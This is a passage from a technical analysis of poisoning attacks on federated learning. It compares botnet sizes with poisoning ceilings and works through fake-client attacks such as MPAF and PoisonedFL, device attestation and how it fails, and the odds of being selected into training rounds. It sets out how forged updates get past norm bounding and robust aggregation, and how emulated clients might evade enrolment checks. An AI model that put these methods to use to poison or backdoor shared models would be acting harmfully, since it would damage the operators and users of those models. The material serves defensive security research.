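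The older infection rate of 0.82 percent is about eight times the ceiling for data poisoning, but it does not by itself refute that ceiling, because an attacker cannot use phones that other criminals have infected without first buying or seizing access to them. The size of individual botnets is a better test of what one attacker can control.

### Dividing botnets by the number of clients

The largest recent botnets consist mostly of television boxes and similar devices. BADBOX 2.0 had compromised more than 10 million of them, according to Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025). If all of these devices could train a model whose population was the 2.8 billion devices mentioned above, the attacker's share would be

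M = 10 million / 2.8 billion ≈ 0.36 percent

This is more than three times the ceiling for data poisoning and 36 times the ceiling for forged updates. However, an infected device is not necessarily an eligible client. BADBOX 2.0 infected uncertified devices that ran the open-source version of Android without Google's security protections. These devices were probably not among the 2.8 billion. A television box is plugged in and online all day, so it meets the charging and network conditions better than a phone does. But to train a Gboard model, it would also need the keyboard, a way past Google's attestation and typed text in the right language, and few people type messages on a television.

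The table below makes the same division for other botnets that researchers have reported, using the same population throughout for comparison.

| Botnet | Main devices | Size | Share of 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireX, 2017 | Phones | 120,000 | 0.004% |
| BADBOX 2.0, 2025 | Uncertified televisions and other devices | over 10 million | 0.36% |
| Kimwolf, January 2026 | Television boxes (two-thirds of the total) | over 2 million | 0.07% |
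| GreedyRat, September 2026 | Television boxes | over 450,000 | 0.016% |
| Midnight Mimosa, October 2026 | Low-cost phones | thousands | below 0.001% |
| XCPE, November 2026 | Television boxes | over 1.3 million | 0.05% |

The Kimwolf figure comes from Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site. The XCPE figure of 1.3 million may be much too low, since a researcher involved in the investigation called it "highly conservative" (Krebs, 2026, *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*). Google estimates that its action against the botnet cut off criminals' access to at least 10 million other compromised devices. Several criminal groups that had done business with XCPE's operator controlled those devices, so they were not a single attacker's botnet.

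WireX and Midnight Mimosa are more relevant to a keyboard because they infected phones. Fortune (2017) reported that WireX controlled 120,000 phones at its peak and used them to flood websites with traffic. If all of those phones had used Gboard, they would have made up 0.012 percent of a billion installations, slightly above the ceiling for forged updates. But flooding a website requires only an app that can use the internet, so the operators would still have needed to gain access to the keyboard on each phone.

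Midnight Mimosa gave its operators deeper access to far fewer phones. Red Code's *Low-cost Android phones ship with residential proxy malware* (2026) reports that the security company Bitdefender found malware in the phones' system software, installed before customers received the phones. The operators could silently install apps, which is closer to the access a model poisoner needs, but the campaign reached only thousands of devices across more than 150 countries in about two years.

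These cases broadly support Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceilings for a model trained across a very large population of phones. The botnets that clearly exceed 0.01 percent consist mainly of devices other than phones, while the phone botnets were either small or did not need control over other apps. However, the list includes only discovered botnets, and some remain hidden for a long time. XLab's researchers infer that GreedyRat had been active for at least four years, and found that security products still detected very few of its files. A poisoner would need much less time, since Gboard's published next-word model trained in five days.

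The comparison would also change if a company trained a model on television boxes, for example to recommend programmes. The infected boxes could then be eligible clients, and the relevant population would be much smaller than 2.8 billion. The company could not rely on keeping them out by excluding uncertified devices. Krebs reports that Google requires manufacturers to pass compatibility and security tests, but XCPE's maker found a way to load its malware when a customer first switched on the box. Google says it has since fixed that weakness.

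### When an attacker could exceed the ceilings

A compromised app or software development kit (SDK) could give an attacker many clients at once. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention this as a way to build a botnet, but assume that the attacker would then exploit unpatched flaws to take over each phone. That takeover is necessary if the malicious code is in an unrelated app. If the code is in the app that does the training, or in an SDK that app includes, it already runs in the same Android sandbox as the training code. It could forge updates from every phone that installs the malicious version, without rooting any of them.

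Android accepts an app update only if it carries the original developer's digital signature, so an attacker would have to steal the signing key or insert malicious code before the developer signs. Attackers do use update channels. GreedyRat spread partly through the channel that delivers updates to television boxes, and XLab's researchers warn that its operators could use the same channel to regain control after losing one of their main domains in November 2026.

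Shejwalkar and colleagues object that anyone with this much control could change the app's behaviour directly, without poisoning a model. An attacker who wants to insert a phrase into a keyboard's suggestions could program the compromised keyboard to show it. That is a good reason to consider poisoning unlikely, but a poisoned model could also reach people who never installed the malicious version, and it could stay in use after the developer had removed the malicious code.

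Small and regional populations are a more common difficulty, because botnets are not spread evenly across countries. Kimwolf, for example, was concentrated in Vietnam, Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States. Suppose 1 percent of a botnet the size of WireX had been phones that trained the Portuguese model for Portugal. Those 1,200 phones would have made up about 0.14 percent of that model's population, above both ceilings, although the whole botnet was only 0.012 percent of a billion installations.

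Coordinated users could poison a model without any malware. If enough people agreed to type the same phrase repeatedly, device attestation would not detect them, because their phones would be genuine and their software unmodified. Reaching 0.1 percent of users would take a million people across all Gboard installations, 16,600 for the Brazilian model and 830 for the Portuguese one. An organised online campaign or a business that pays people to type could recruit enough people for either of the last two.

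Campaigns against app ratings show that people coordinate in similar ways. Android Authority reports that Google blocked 160 million spam ratings and reviews in 2025, including organised attempts to lower an app's score. Google says this prevented an average drop of half a star for the targeted apps. However, leaving a bad review takes a minute and has a visible result, while a keyboard campaign would need people to type the phrase many times on phones that later met the conditions for training, with no immediate sign that it was working.

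An operator would also struggle to classify such a campaign as an attack, because a keyboard is supposed to learn new expressions when many people start using them, and a coordinated joke or political slogan can look much like ordinary slang. Fixed limits on each phone's influence would reduce the effect of a small group, but they would not help the operator distinguish organised typing from genuine popularity.

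Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge one plausible way to control more than 10 percent of clients, which is to work for the company that makes the app. They argue that such an insider would probably control the server too. The attacker could then alter the model directly, and rules that protect an honest server from dishonest clients would no longer help. Research that assumes a large share of malicious clients usually also assumes an honest server, so this example does not justify its assumptions.

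The argument is weaker where a company separates access to the app's code from access to the training servers. An employee who can change a keyboard's code may have no authority over the servers, and another team may review changes to both. Google's newest system separates the two further, because phones release their data only to approved server programs. An insider who altered the app could still make phones upload invented text, even if secretly changing the training program were much harder. This separation is also normal in federations of independent organisations, where an employee of one member may control its client but have no access to the central server.

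## Fake clients and the checks meant to keep them out

Breaking into real phones is expensive, which keeps M low in a large population. The fake clients that Cao and Gong propose avoid most of that expense, because an attacker who runs them in emulators needs only computing power and a way to get them through enrolment.

If F fake clients join N genuine ones, the attacker's share is

M = F/(N + F)

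An attacker can add fake clients without compromising anyone's phone, so the malicious share of clients depends on how many fakes the server admits. For Gboard's Portuguese model in Portugal, with 830,000 phones, about 8,400 fakes would make up 1 percent of clients and about 92,000 would make up 10 percent. With a billion installations, the same shares would require about 10 million and 111 million fakes. Fakes can also report that they are ready at any hour, so the server may select them more often than genuine phones.

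### Dragging the model toward a bad one

Fake clients have no users and therefore no genuine data, which earlier attacks needed in order to work out a harmful update. Cao and Gong's attack, MPAF, does without it. The attacker chooses a bad model w′, for example one with random parameters, whose answers are no better than guesses. Whenever the server selects a fake client, the client receives the current model w and sends back

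λ(w′ − w)

Each fake client sends λ(w′ − w), where w is the current model, w′ is the bad model, and λ magnifies the difference between them. Suppose the model has one parameter, now at 2, the bad model's value is 5, and λ is 10. Every fake client sends 30. If the parameter has moved to 2.5 by the next round, they all send 25, which still pushes it toward 5. The attacker does not need to know which aggregation rule the server uses.

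Cao and Gong simulated 1,000 genuine clients and, by default, 100 fake ones. They call this 10 percent because they divide by the number of genuine clients, but as a share of all clients, M is 9.1 percent. All clients took part in every round by default, and λ was a million. The three tasks were recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), recognising items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and sorting shoppers into 100 types by what they had bought (Purchase).

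Under plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model's accuracy to chance. Two cruder attacks did the same, one by sending magnified random noise and the other by reversing the model's latest change. This result therefore adds little to Blanchard and colleagues' proof that a single client can force an average to any value.

The results for the trimmed mean are more informative. With 100 fake clients, MPAF cut accuracy on Purchase by 32 percentage points, while the cruder attacks cut it by at most 4. With 250, the loss grew to 49 points. MPAF caused these losses even though Cao and Gong gave the server the exact number of fakes in each round, an unrealistic advantage that let it trim that many values from each end.

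Trimming fails here because it also removes honest values. Suppose five honest clients send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 for one parameter, as they might when the model has almost finished learning. Their mean is 0. One fake client adds 1,000. The trimmed mean drops the 1,000, but it also drops −0.2 from the other end, and what remains is

(−0.1 + 0 + 0.1 + 0.2)/4 = 0.05

The parameter still moves in the attacker's direction even though the server has discarded the forged value. The shift is so small that it matters only if it repeats in the same direction over many rounds. Cao and Gong suspect that the cruder attacks failed because their shifts went in different directions and cancelled out.

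They also tested norm bounding, the defense that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider sufficient at realistic values of M. On Fashion-MNIST, they clipped every update before applying the trimmed mean and tried a range of thresholds. The best accuracy under attack was 0.68, compared with 0.85 with neither an attack nor clipping. Tighter thresholds narrowed the accuracy gap between the attacked and unattacked models, but mainly by making the unattacked model worse.

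Cao and Gong report accuracy close to guessing when plain averaging replaces the trimmed mean. Xie and colleagues later found that MPAF did less damage to the same combination of clipping and averaging. In their test on Fashion-MNIST, it raised the error rate from 15.6 to 43.7 percent, although they used a larger share of fake clients. They set the clipping threshold in each round to the average length of the genuine updates, which a real server could only estimate. The effectiveness of norm bounding against fake clients thus depends heavily on the threshold.

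### Equipping fakes with real data

*Fake or Compromised?* compares the damage and cost of fake and compromised clients. In its botnet example, a hijacked device costs $1, but only 1 percent of devices have the target app, so a compromised client costs $100. A fake client costs $1 because any hijacked device will do. These fakes therefore run on real devices rather than emulators, which might cost even less. Amir Houmansadr co-wrote both this paper and, with Shejwalkar, the sceptics' paper.

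*Fake or Compromised?* also introduces a hybrid attacker, who compromises a few real clients and uses their data to equip many fakes:

1. The attacker copies the training data from the few compromised clients.
2. An image generator trained on this data produces more examples of the same kind.
3. The attacker trains on the synthetic examples to learn what honest updates look like.
4. Starting from the average of those updates, the attacker moves as far in a harmful direction as the server's aggregation rule will tolerate.
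5. Every fake and compromised client that the server selects sends the result.

The experiments below used CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, divided among 1,000 clients. The server chose 25 clients per round for 2,000 rounds, and malicious clients made up 10 percent of the total. The norm bound τ was 0.5.

| Attacker | Compromised | Fake | Cost | Accuracy with norm bounding | Accuracy with Multi-Krum |
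|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | – | 78.9% | 83.4% |
| Fake clients only | 0 | 112 | $112 | 52.5% | 82.1% |
| Hybrid, one real client | 1 | 110 | $111 | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Hybrid, five real clients | 5 | 106 | $500 | 44.8% | 35.7% |
| Compromised clients only | 100 | 0 | $10,000 | 41.7% | 34.2% |

These figures are the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training, so the final model may have been worse. Against norm bounding, spending $10,000 instead of $112 gained the attacker only about 11 points. Fake clients running MPAF had almost no effect against Multi-Krum, which excluded their updates because they looked nothing like the honest ones. Data from a single real client was enough for fake clients to have a larger effect.

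The generator made the attack much more effective, despite the limited quality of its images. The single compromised client had no examples of three of the ten classes and only one photograph of an aeroplane, which the generator more or less memorised. When the attacker had five real clients, Multi-Krum lost 47.8 points if the fake clients used generated images, but only 6.5 if they used copies of the real clients' photographs. Copied data made the reference updates too similar to each other, which left the attacker less room to find a harmful update that would pass. For some tasks, suitable public data could replace the compromised clients altogether.

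The same experiments show why a fixed norm bound weakens over time. Honest updates shrink as the model converges. After about round 1,500 they were shorter than τ, while the server was still scaling the forged ones down to τ, so each forged update counted for more than an honest one. An operator could lower τ as training proceeds. Setting it low from the start hurts performance, since without an attack the model reached 83.7 percent when τ was 2.0 but only 78.9 percent when τ was 0.5.

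The dollar figures apply to a population of 1,000. At the same prices, controlling 10 percent of the clients for Gboard's Portuguese model would cost about $92,000 with fake clients and $8.3 million with compromised phones. The ratio between the two prices is the same at either scale, but it follows directly from the assumption that 1 percent of hijacked devices have the app, and it would shrink if the share were higher. The estimate also leaves out the cost of getting past enrolment checks.

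### Pushing the same way for thousands of rounds

Xie and colleagues presented a stronger attack, PoisonedFL, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. It needs no genuine data, and it corrects a weakness they had found in MPAF. MPAF pushes each parameter toward its value in the bad model, so the push reverses whenever the parameter passes that value. In a test on handwritten digits, more than 35 percent of the entries in MPAF's updates changed sign from one round to the next late in training, and much of the attack's effect cancelled out.

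In PoisonedFL, the attacker randomly assigns each parameter a direction, up or down, and all fake clients push it that way until training ends. The attack needs no target model because almost any trained model fails once it has moved far enough in a random direction. To get past filters, the fake clients imitate the relative sizes of the entries in honest updates, which the attacker estimates from how the shared model changed in the previous round.

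The attacker also needs to know how large to make the forged updates. To find out, the attacker counts how many of the shared model's parameters moved in their assigned direction over the last 50 rounds. If the server were discarding every forged update, about half would match by chance. A count clearly above half means the attack is getting through. Otherwise, the fake clients send smaller updates. The attacker can therefore use the shared model, which every selected client must receive, to check whether an unknown defense is working.

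The tests used 1,200 genuine and 240 fake clients, so the fake share, M, was 16.7 percent. Each round included a tenth of all clients. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates, PoisonedFL reduced the model's accuracy to chance or close to it in 29 of 45 cases. The table gives error rates for handwritten digits, where random guessing is wrong 90 percent of the time. FLAME is a defense that groups similar clients and discards suspicious groups.

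| Server's rule | No attack | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 2.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Norm bounding | 2.3% | 31.0% | 90.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 11.3% | 88.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1% | 2.8% | 75.3% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.7% | 88.6% |

Multi-Krum's success against crude fakes in *Fake or Compromised?* therefore does not extend to carefully designed ones. Some defenses still helped in some tests, though. On the Purchase dataset, FLAME limited the rise in the error rate to 28.1 percent, from 12.3 percent. On CIFAR-10, when Xie and colleagues reduced the number of fakes to 5 percent of the number of genuine clients, Multi-Krum and FLAME still worked, while the other defenses failed.

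Another defense tested against PoisonedFL targeted the attack's consistency, grouping clients by how rarely the signs in their updates changed. It detected the fake clients accurately until the attacker began flipping a small random share of signs each round. Once that share passed about 8 percent, detection failed completely and the attack still worked. A server like Gboard's would struggle to run this test anyway, because its clients are anonymous phones that return only a few times.

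Two features of the simulation favour the attacker. Training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds, which gives small malicious changes more time to add up than the 530 to 5,000 rounds of the published Gboard runs. More importantly, the smallest number of fakes tested was 1 percent of the number of genuine clients, about a hundred times Shejwalkar and colleagues' ceiling for forged updates. PoisonedFL is strong evidence that norm bounding is not enough once thousands of fakes have joined a population like Portugal's, but it does not show what 83 fakes could do there.

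Some attack researchers doubt that so many fake clients could join. *XFED*, whose attack also aims to lower overall accuracy, argues that fake clients are of limited use against well-secured systems because they must get past client verification. It proposes malware that infects genuine phones and forges an update on each one without communication between them. This removes the need to coordinate a botnet, but the attacker again has to break into each phone used in the attack.

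### How a server checks that a phone is real

Device attestation is the main obstacle for emulators. It relies on a secret key that the manufacturer stores in a protected part of the phone's processor, where ordinary software cannot read it. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023) describes the exchange for SafetyNet, a Google service for Android. With a hardware key, the process is roughly as follows:

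1. The app's server sends the phone a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The app passes the nonce to the phone's attestation service, which examines the device and the app for signs of tampering.
3. The phone signs evidence about its hardware and system software with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In Google's service, Google's own server evaluates the results and returns a signed verdict.
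4. The app forwards the signed verdict to its server.
5. The server checks the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and decides whether the phone and app are acceptable.

An emulator can identify itself as any model of phone, but it doesn't have a manufacturer's key to sign that identification. The nonce stops an attacker from reusing a recorded valid response. The last check has to run on the server, because an attacker who has altered the app could remove any check that runs on the phone.

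Google has since replaced SafetyNet with Play Integrity. Since 2025, its standard verdict has been based on hardware-backed evidence on phones with Android 13 or later, while older versions still rely on weaker signals. With App Attest, Apple's counterpart for iPhones, the app creates a key inside the phone's security chip, and Apple certifies that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app on a genuine device.

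Phones take part in Google's federated training anonymously, so Google uses attestation to exclude emulators without identifying the phones' owners. Bonawitz and colleagues describe it as only "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices.

Attestation can fail in several ways. If someone extracts the key from one genuine phone, fakes can use it until the manufacturer revokes it. One genuine phone might also answer for many fakes, and a server that has promised anonymity will find it harder to notice that the answers come from the same phone. The attestation service can limit how many verdicts it issues to each phone, but the operator has to use that limit.

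Developers can also implement the check badly. There is little evidence on how often they do, since the 2023 review found only one study of how Android apps used SafetyNet's attestation.

An ordinary verdict also describes the phone and app only at the moment of the check, and the software could change before training starts. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes extending the check to the training itself. The server issues a new nonce in every round. While the client trains, a protected recorder logs the path the program takes through its instructions and how it uses important variables. The server accepts the update only if the log matches what the genuine program could have done.

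This would block MPAF and PoisonedFL, whose updates do not come from training. But a genuine program running on invented data would pass the check, so the attacker could still poison data.

Attestation also cannot exclude genuine, unmodified phones that an attacker has bought. But 92,000 phones at $25 each would cost $2.3 million, while the same number of emulators would cost very little. The phones also have to run the genuine software, so the attacker can use them only to poison data. A working check therefore makes extra clients much more expensive and rules out the stronger kind of attack.

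### Clients that cannot prove what they are

Google is unusually well placed to enforce attestation because it controls the keyboard, the training server and the service that issues the verdicts. Apple has similar control over iPhones. *Fake or Compromised?* accepts that attackers cannot inject large numbers of fake clients into Gboard or Siri, but warns that applications built on other companies' software may be vulnerable.

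*Project Florida* (Madrigal Diaz, Manoel and colleagues, 2023) describes Microsoft's federated learning platform, which requires every device to present an attestation certificate before it can join. The platform's software kit supports a wide range of operating systems, so phones, tablets and laptops can all take part in training. However, its authentication service had built-in checks for only two kinds of certificate, from Google's Play Integrity and Huawei's SysIntegrity, both for Android devices. Developers who wanted to train on laptops would have had to supply their own check.

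The developer of an ordinary phone app can use Play Integrity or App Attest too, but has to decide what to do with phones that fail. Some will belong to attackers, while others will be old, lack Google's services or run an alternative version of Android that their owners chose. Excluding them all makes the model less representative of the app's users, but admitting them lets attackers pass off fake clients as old or modified phones. The developer can compromise by admitting phones with weaker evidence that they are genuine but limiting how many take part in a round, which caps the attacker's share even if all of them are fake.

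Internet-of-Things devices such as cameras and routers are even harder to check. They come from many manufacturers, no single company issues verdicts for all of them, and many cheap models have no protected key. *Fake or Compromised?* considers them the natural setting for its hybrid attacker, who could install the target app on hijacked cameras that lack it. Because those cameras are real hardware, even a check that kept out emulators might admit them.

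| Setting | Likely check | What an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Keyboard or assistant made by the platform's owner | Attestation of device and app | Genuine phones, or a flaw in attestation |
| Another company's app on recent phones | The same services, if the developer uses them properly | The same, or a mistake by the developer |
| App that admits older phones | Weaker evidence for some clients | Fakes that resemble old phones |
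| Cameras, routers and similar equipment | Varies by manufacturer, sometimes none | Emulated or hijacked devices |

### Is it enough to fix enrolment first?

Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that a provider with millions of fake clients should fix its attestation first, but they do not try to show that norm bounding would work against so many. The advice is sensible for an operator, because fake accounts on that scale would also distort the provider's statistics, ratings and advertising, and rejecting a fake client when it tries to join is simpler than limiting its influence in every round.

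Attestation is an incomplete answer to Cao and Gong. The sceptics' experiments show that norm bounding works when M is small, but they do not test whether attestation can keep M small. The claim that simple defenses are enough now depends on both. Relying on attestation is reasonable for Gboard, because the control exists and Google has strong reasons to maintain it, but a network of cheap cameras may not have it.

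The control also has to reject nearly every fake. Suppose an attacker tries to enrol a million fakes in the population of 0.83 million phones that trained the Portuguese model. To keep them below 1 percent of all clients, the server has to reject about 99.2 percent of them, and to keep them below 0.01 percent, it has to reject more than 99.99 percent. Such rates are plausible for a cryptographic check, which an emulator without a key fails every time. But an attacker who found a way around the check could get every fake through, and M would then jump from almost nothing to more than half.

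Such a failure would do less damage in Google's newer system, where clients cannot forge updates, so the formulas behind MPAF and PoisonedFL would not work. Attestation would still matter, because fake clients could upload invented text, and the estimate that data poisoners control at most 0.1 percent of clients does not apply to fakes.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tests a system that admits only clients with a valid credential. The system rejected every fake client in every round, and the model did as well as it had without an attack. Norm clipping had not separated out fake clients that trained normally on real health records with reversed labels, because their updates resembled honest ones.

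The credential check did not protect against members who already held credentials. When the two clients with the most data reversed their labels, the model's score fell to 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204 in three runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Adding a robust rule that took the median of the clients' values for each parameter kept the score at 0.893. The median alone had failed when half of the clients were fake, but it worked once the credential check kept the fakes out.

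## What random selection does to an attacker's chances

Compromised and fake clients can affect a model only in rounds when the server selects them. Cross-device systems pick a few hundred to several thousand phones from a population of millions, so an attacker with few phones misses many rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness they observed in plain averaging to this sampling. How much it protects a real system depends on how many clients the server selects per round and how it combines their updates.

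### The chance of getting into a round

Let m be the attacker's share of all clients as a fraction, so that M = 0.01 percent means m = 0.0001. If the server chooses uniformly at random, each place in a round goes to an honest client with probability 1 − m. All n places go to honest clients with probability (1 − m)^n, so the chance that a round contains at least one malicious client is

1 − (1 − m)^n

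This treats the n choices as independent. A real server does not pick the same phone twice in a round, so the number of malicious clients follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. The difference is negligible when n is much smaller than N.

For n = 50 and M = 0.01 percent, the attacker's chance of being selected in a given round is about 0.5 percent, or one round in 200. Over 500 rounds, however, the server fills 25,000 places, and the attacker can expect 25,000 × 0.0001 = 2.5 of them. The chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.9999^25,000, or about 92 percent.

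| Clients per round (n) | Rounds with an attacker, M = 0.01% | Expected selections in 500 rounds | Rounds with an attacker, M = 0.1% | Expected selections in 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 4.9% | 25 |
| 500 | 4.9% | 25 | 39% | 250 |
| 5,000 | 39% | 250 | 99.3% | 2,500 |
| 6,500 | 48% | 325 | 99.9% | 3,250 |

### Large rounds expose plain averaging

Under plain averaging, one forged update can ruin the model, so the outcome depends on whether a round includes a forger. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the round size n while holding M at 1 percent, and found that larger rounds made forged updates more damaging under plain averaging. Round size had no noticeable effect on data poisoning, or on forged updates against the defenses they tested.

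Their main experiments used 25 or 50 clients per round, although they note that production systems may use up to 5,000. At M = 0.01 percent, a forger appears in about one round in 200 when n is 50, but in about one round in every two or three when n is 5,000. Small simulated rounds therefore make plain averaging look safer than it would be in a large production system. Gboard's rounds grew from a few hundred phones to 6,500 for privacy, which removed much of the protection that sampling would have given plain averaging.

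The way Shejwalkar and colleagues measured damage adds to this problem. They recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, with and without the attack. They also say that under plain averaging, the model stops learning once the server selects a forger. If that first happened in round 400 of 500, the recorded accuracy would predate the attack, and the damage would look small even if the final model were useless. With 50 clients per round and M at 0.01 percent, the server first selects a forger after 200 rounds on average, which leaves plenty of time for the model to reach a good score. With 5,000 clients per round, the server would select one almost immediately.

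Cao and Gong object that a forger might be selected near the end of training. By the same arithmetic, the chance that at least one is selected in the last ten rounds is about 5 percent when n is 50 and above 99 percent when n is 5,000. An operator who saved earlier versions of the model could replace the ruined one with one of them, but the attacker could attack again when training resumed.

### Under norm bounding, the size of the round matters much less

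With updates capped at length τ, k malicious clients can add at most kτ/n to a round's average. The expected value of k is mn, so the expected contribution is at most

(mn) · τ/n = mτ

The number of clients per round doesn't change the attacker's expected influence on the average. At M = 0.01 percent, a round of 50 contains an attacker about once in 200 rounds, and that attacker can move the average by 0.02τ. A round of 5,000 contains an attacker much more often, but each can move the average by only 0.0002τ. In both cases the expected influence is 0.0001τ per round, but with smaller rounds it is concentrated in fewer of them.

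If the server's step size η is 1, the attacker's direct contributions over 500 rounds therefore add up to at most 0.05τ on average. That is a twentieth of the distance one full-length update would move the model if applied alone. The calculation supports Shejwalkar and colleagues on the point most important to their argument, because their results for norm bounding should carry over to larger rounds much better than their results for plain averaging.

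However, the bound only limits how far the model can be moved, and a small change in a well-chosen direction can do more harm than a larger random one. Later honest training then starts from the shifted model. An attacker also tends to send longer updates than honest clients. In a digit-recognition experiment by Sun and colleagues, 90 percent of honest updates had a length below 2 in most rounds, while the thresholds they tested ranged from 3 to 10. At a threshold of 10, a forged update could be more than five times as long as most honest ones.

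The bound also assumes that every update has equal weight. If the server gives more weight to clients that report more data, a forger can report a large amount. For this reason, *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* calls such weighting unsafe without further precautions.

### When a small round has a malicious majority

Robust aggregation rules such as the trimmed mean fail in a different way. They tolerate malicious clients up to some limit below half of the round, and a small random sample can exceed that limit even if the whole population does not. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, calculated how large a sample must be to avoid this. A server that wants to get through T rounds with probability p, without ever drawing too many malicious clients, can do so if n is at least

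ln(4T/(1 − p)) / D + 2, where D = −½ · ln(4m(1 − m))

The server rounds the fraction up before adding 2. D measures how far the attacker's share, m, is from one half, so the required sample grows quickly as m approaches one half. For 500 rounds and a 99 percent chance of success, the formula gives 26 clients per round if the attacker has 10 percent of clients, 57 if the attacker has 20 percent, and 6 if the attacker has 0.01 percent.

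In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues found that training with a robust rule failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Small rounds are risky because they can include too many malicious clients by chance. With ten clients per round, at least half would be malicious in nearly 3 percent of rounds, or about 14 rounds in a run of 500. A server that has admitted many fake clients faces this danger, but at the shares of malicious clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, a malicious majority in a production-sized round is practically impossible.

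### Two examples that overstate the difficulty

Chen and colleagues use two calculations to argue that attack papers assume too much participation. In both, the server selects ten of 100 clients per round.

For the first, they calculate that an attacker must control 71 clients to get at least four into a round with 99 percent probability. That is correct if the ten clients are chosen independently, but a real round chooses them without replacement, so 69 are enough. Either way, it is demanding to assume that four attackers always take part. But an attack may not need four every time. An attacker with 40 of the 100 clients would have four per round on average, and at least four in about 63 percent of rounds.

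The second calculation is more misleading. A client has a 10 percent chance of selection in each round, so Chen and colleagues put the chance of attacking in five rounds running at 0.1^5, or 0.001 percent, and call this almost impossible. The figure is right for one particular client, but an attacker with several clients needs only one of them in each round. With ten attackers among the 100, a round contains at least one with probability

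1 − C(90, 10)/C(100, 10) ≈ 0.67

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. The chance for five given rounds is 0.67^5, or about 13 percent. If any five consecutive rounds will do, such a run is complete after about 20 rounds on average.

An attacker can take part in five consecutive rounds even at M = 0.01 percent if the rounds are large. With 5,000 clients per round, the chance of taking part in all of five given rounds is about 0.9 percent, and the average wait for such a run is about 170 rounds. Limits on how often one phone trains would not prevent this, because a different compromised phone could take part each time. However, the attacker would usually control only one or two of the 5,000 clients in each round, which would have little effect under norm bounding.

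### When some clients are likelier to be selected

All of these figures assume that every client has the same chance of selection. Suppose instead that each malicious client is r times as likely to be selected as an honest one. The attacker's share of places then becomes

rm / (rm + 1 − m)

which is close to rm when m is small. A fourfold advantage turns 0.01 percent into 0.04 percent. For n = 5,000, it raises the share of rounds with an attacker from 39 to 86 percent, and it makes the bound on influence under norm clipping four times as large.

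Keeping compromised phones plugged in could raise an attacker's share of updates to roughly four times its share of available phones. This estimate comes from Google's Japanese keyboard run, in which only about a quarter of the available phones contributed, and it assumes that every compromised phone would contribute as often as the average phone in that quarter.

The attacker's advantage also changes with the time of day. Suppose 1,000 compromised phones are always ready, while 4 million honest phones are ready at night and 1 million at midday. The attacker then controls 0.025 percent of the ready phones at night and 0.1 percent at midday.

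Speed also helps an attacker, but how much depends on the system. Where rounds have deadlines, an attacker who always finished on time would upload at most a third more updates than the average phone, given the 75 percent upload rate in Google's published sample. In asynchronous training, where the server accepts updates as they arrive, the gain could be much larger if a phone can start again as soon as it finishes. If the server instead gives the free place to another phone at random, each selection still yields only one update, and a fast client benefits mainly because its update is less out of date, which gives it more weight in a system like Meta's.

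Chen and colleagues point out that a malicious client is more likely to finish late if its attack needs extra computation. The attack in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* is slower than ordinary training, but the paper argues that an attacker can compensate by using hardware several times faster than the slowest phone the server allows. That is easy for someone running fake clients on a powerful computer, but harder with a botnet of cheap phones.

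Selection rules that favour useful clients give an attacker another way to improve its chances. Cho and Wang (2020) showed in *Client Selection in Federated Learning* that training can converge up to three times as fast if the server favours clients on whose data the current model performs badly. The model would also perform badly on deliberately mislabelled data, so the server would favour a client that held it. Suppose the server draws 100 candidates at random and trains on the ten that report the highest errors. An attacker who always reports a huge error is selected whenever it is among the 100 (unless more than ten candidates do the same), ten times as often as under random selection.

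Some selection methods score clients instead of choosing them purely at random. Oort, which *Lotto* (2024) describes as the state of the art, scores them on the quality of their data and the speed of their devices. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2022) warns that malicious clients can change their behaviour or data to get selected. For example, if a server favours very small updates, an attacker can use such updates to plant a backdoor. Google's and Apple's published selection rules do not use such scores, so this weakness concerns systems that do.

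Limits on participation cap the attacker's advantage, r. If each phone can contribute at most c times and the average phone contributes a times, r cannot exceed c/a. Under the loosest limit Gboard's timer set, eight contributions per run, an always-ready phone could have contributed at most about twice as often as the average phone in Portugal (8/4) and almost six times as often in Brazil (8/1.4).

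The timer can help a forger who ignores it, because it keeps honest phones out of the pool for a while after they train. In the extreme case, if the server selected the same 83 forging phones in every round of the Portuguese run, they would fill 1.3 percent of the places despite being only 0.01 percent of the population.

It is hard to tell from existing experiments how much these effects change the success of real attacks. Chen and colleagues simulated slow devices and poor connections, but they changed how uneven the clients' data was at the same time, so their results do not isolate the effect of unequal selection.

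### Attacks on a fixed schedule

Many attack papers place one attacker in every round, or in every tenth round, instead of drawing malicious clients at random. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) defends this practice on the grounds that results vary less and are easier to compare.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the timing of attacks matters. They simulated 3,383 clients, with 30 selected per round, and compared random selection with one attacker at fixed intervals, keeping the average number of attackers the same. At M = 3.3 percent, the fixed schedule had one attacker in every round, while random selection leaves about 37 percent of rounds with none and puts two or more in about 26 percent. The backdoors behaved similarly under both, though the fixed schedule was slightly more effective.

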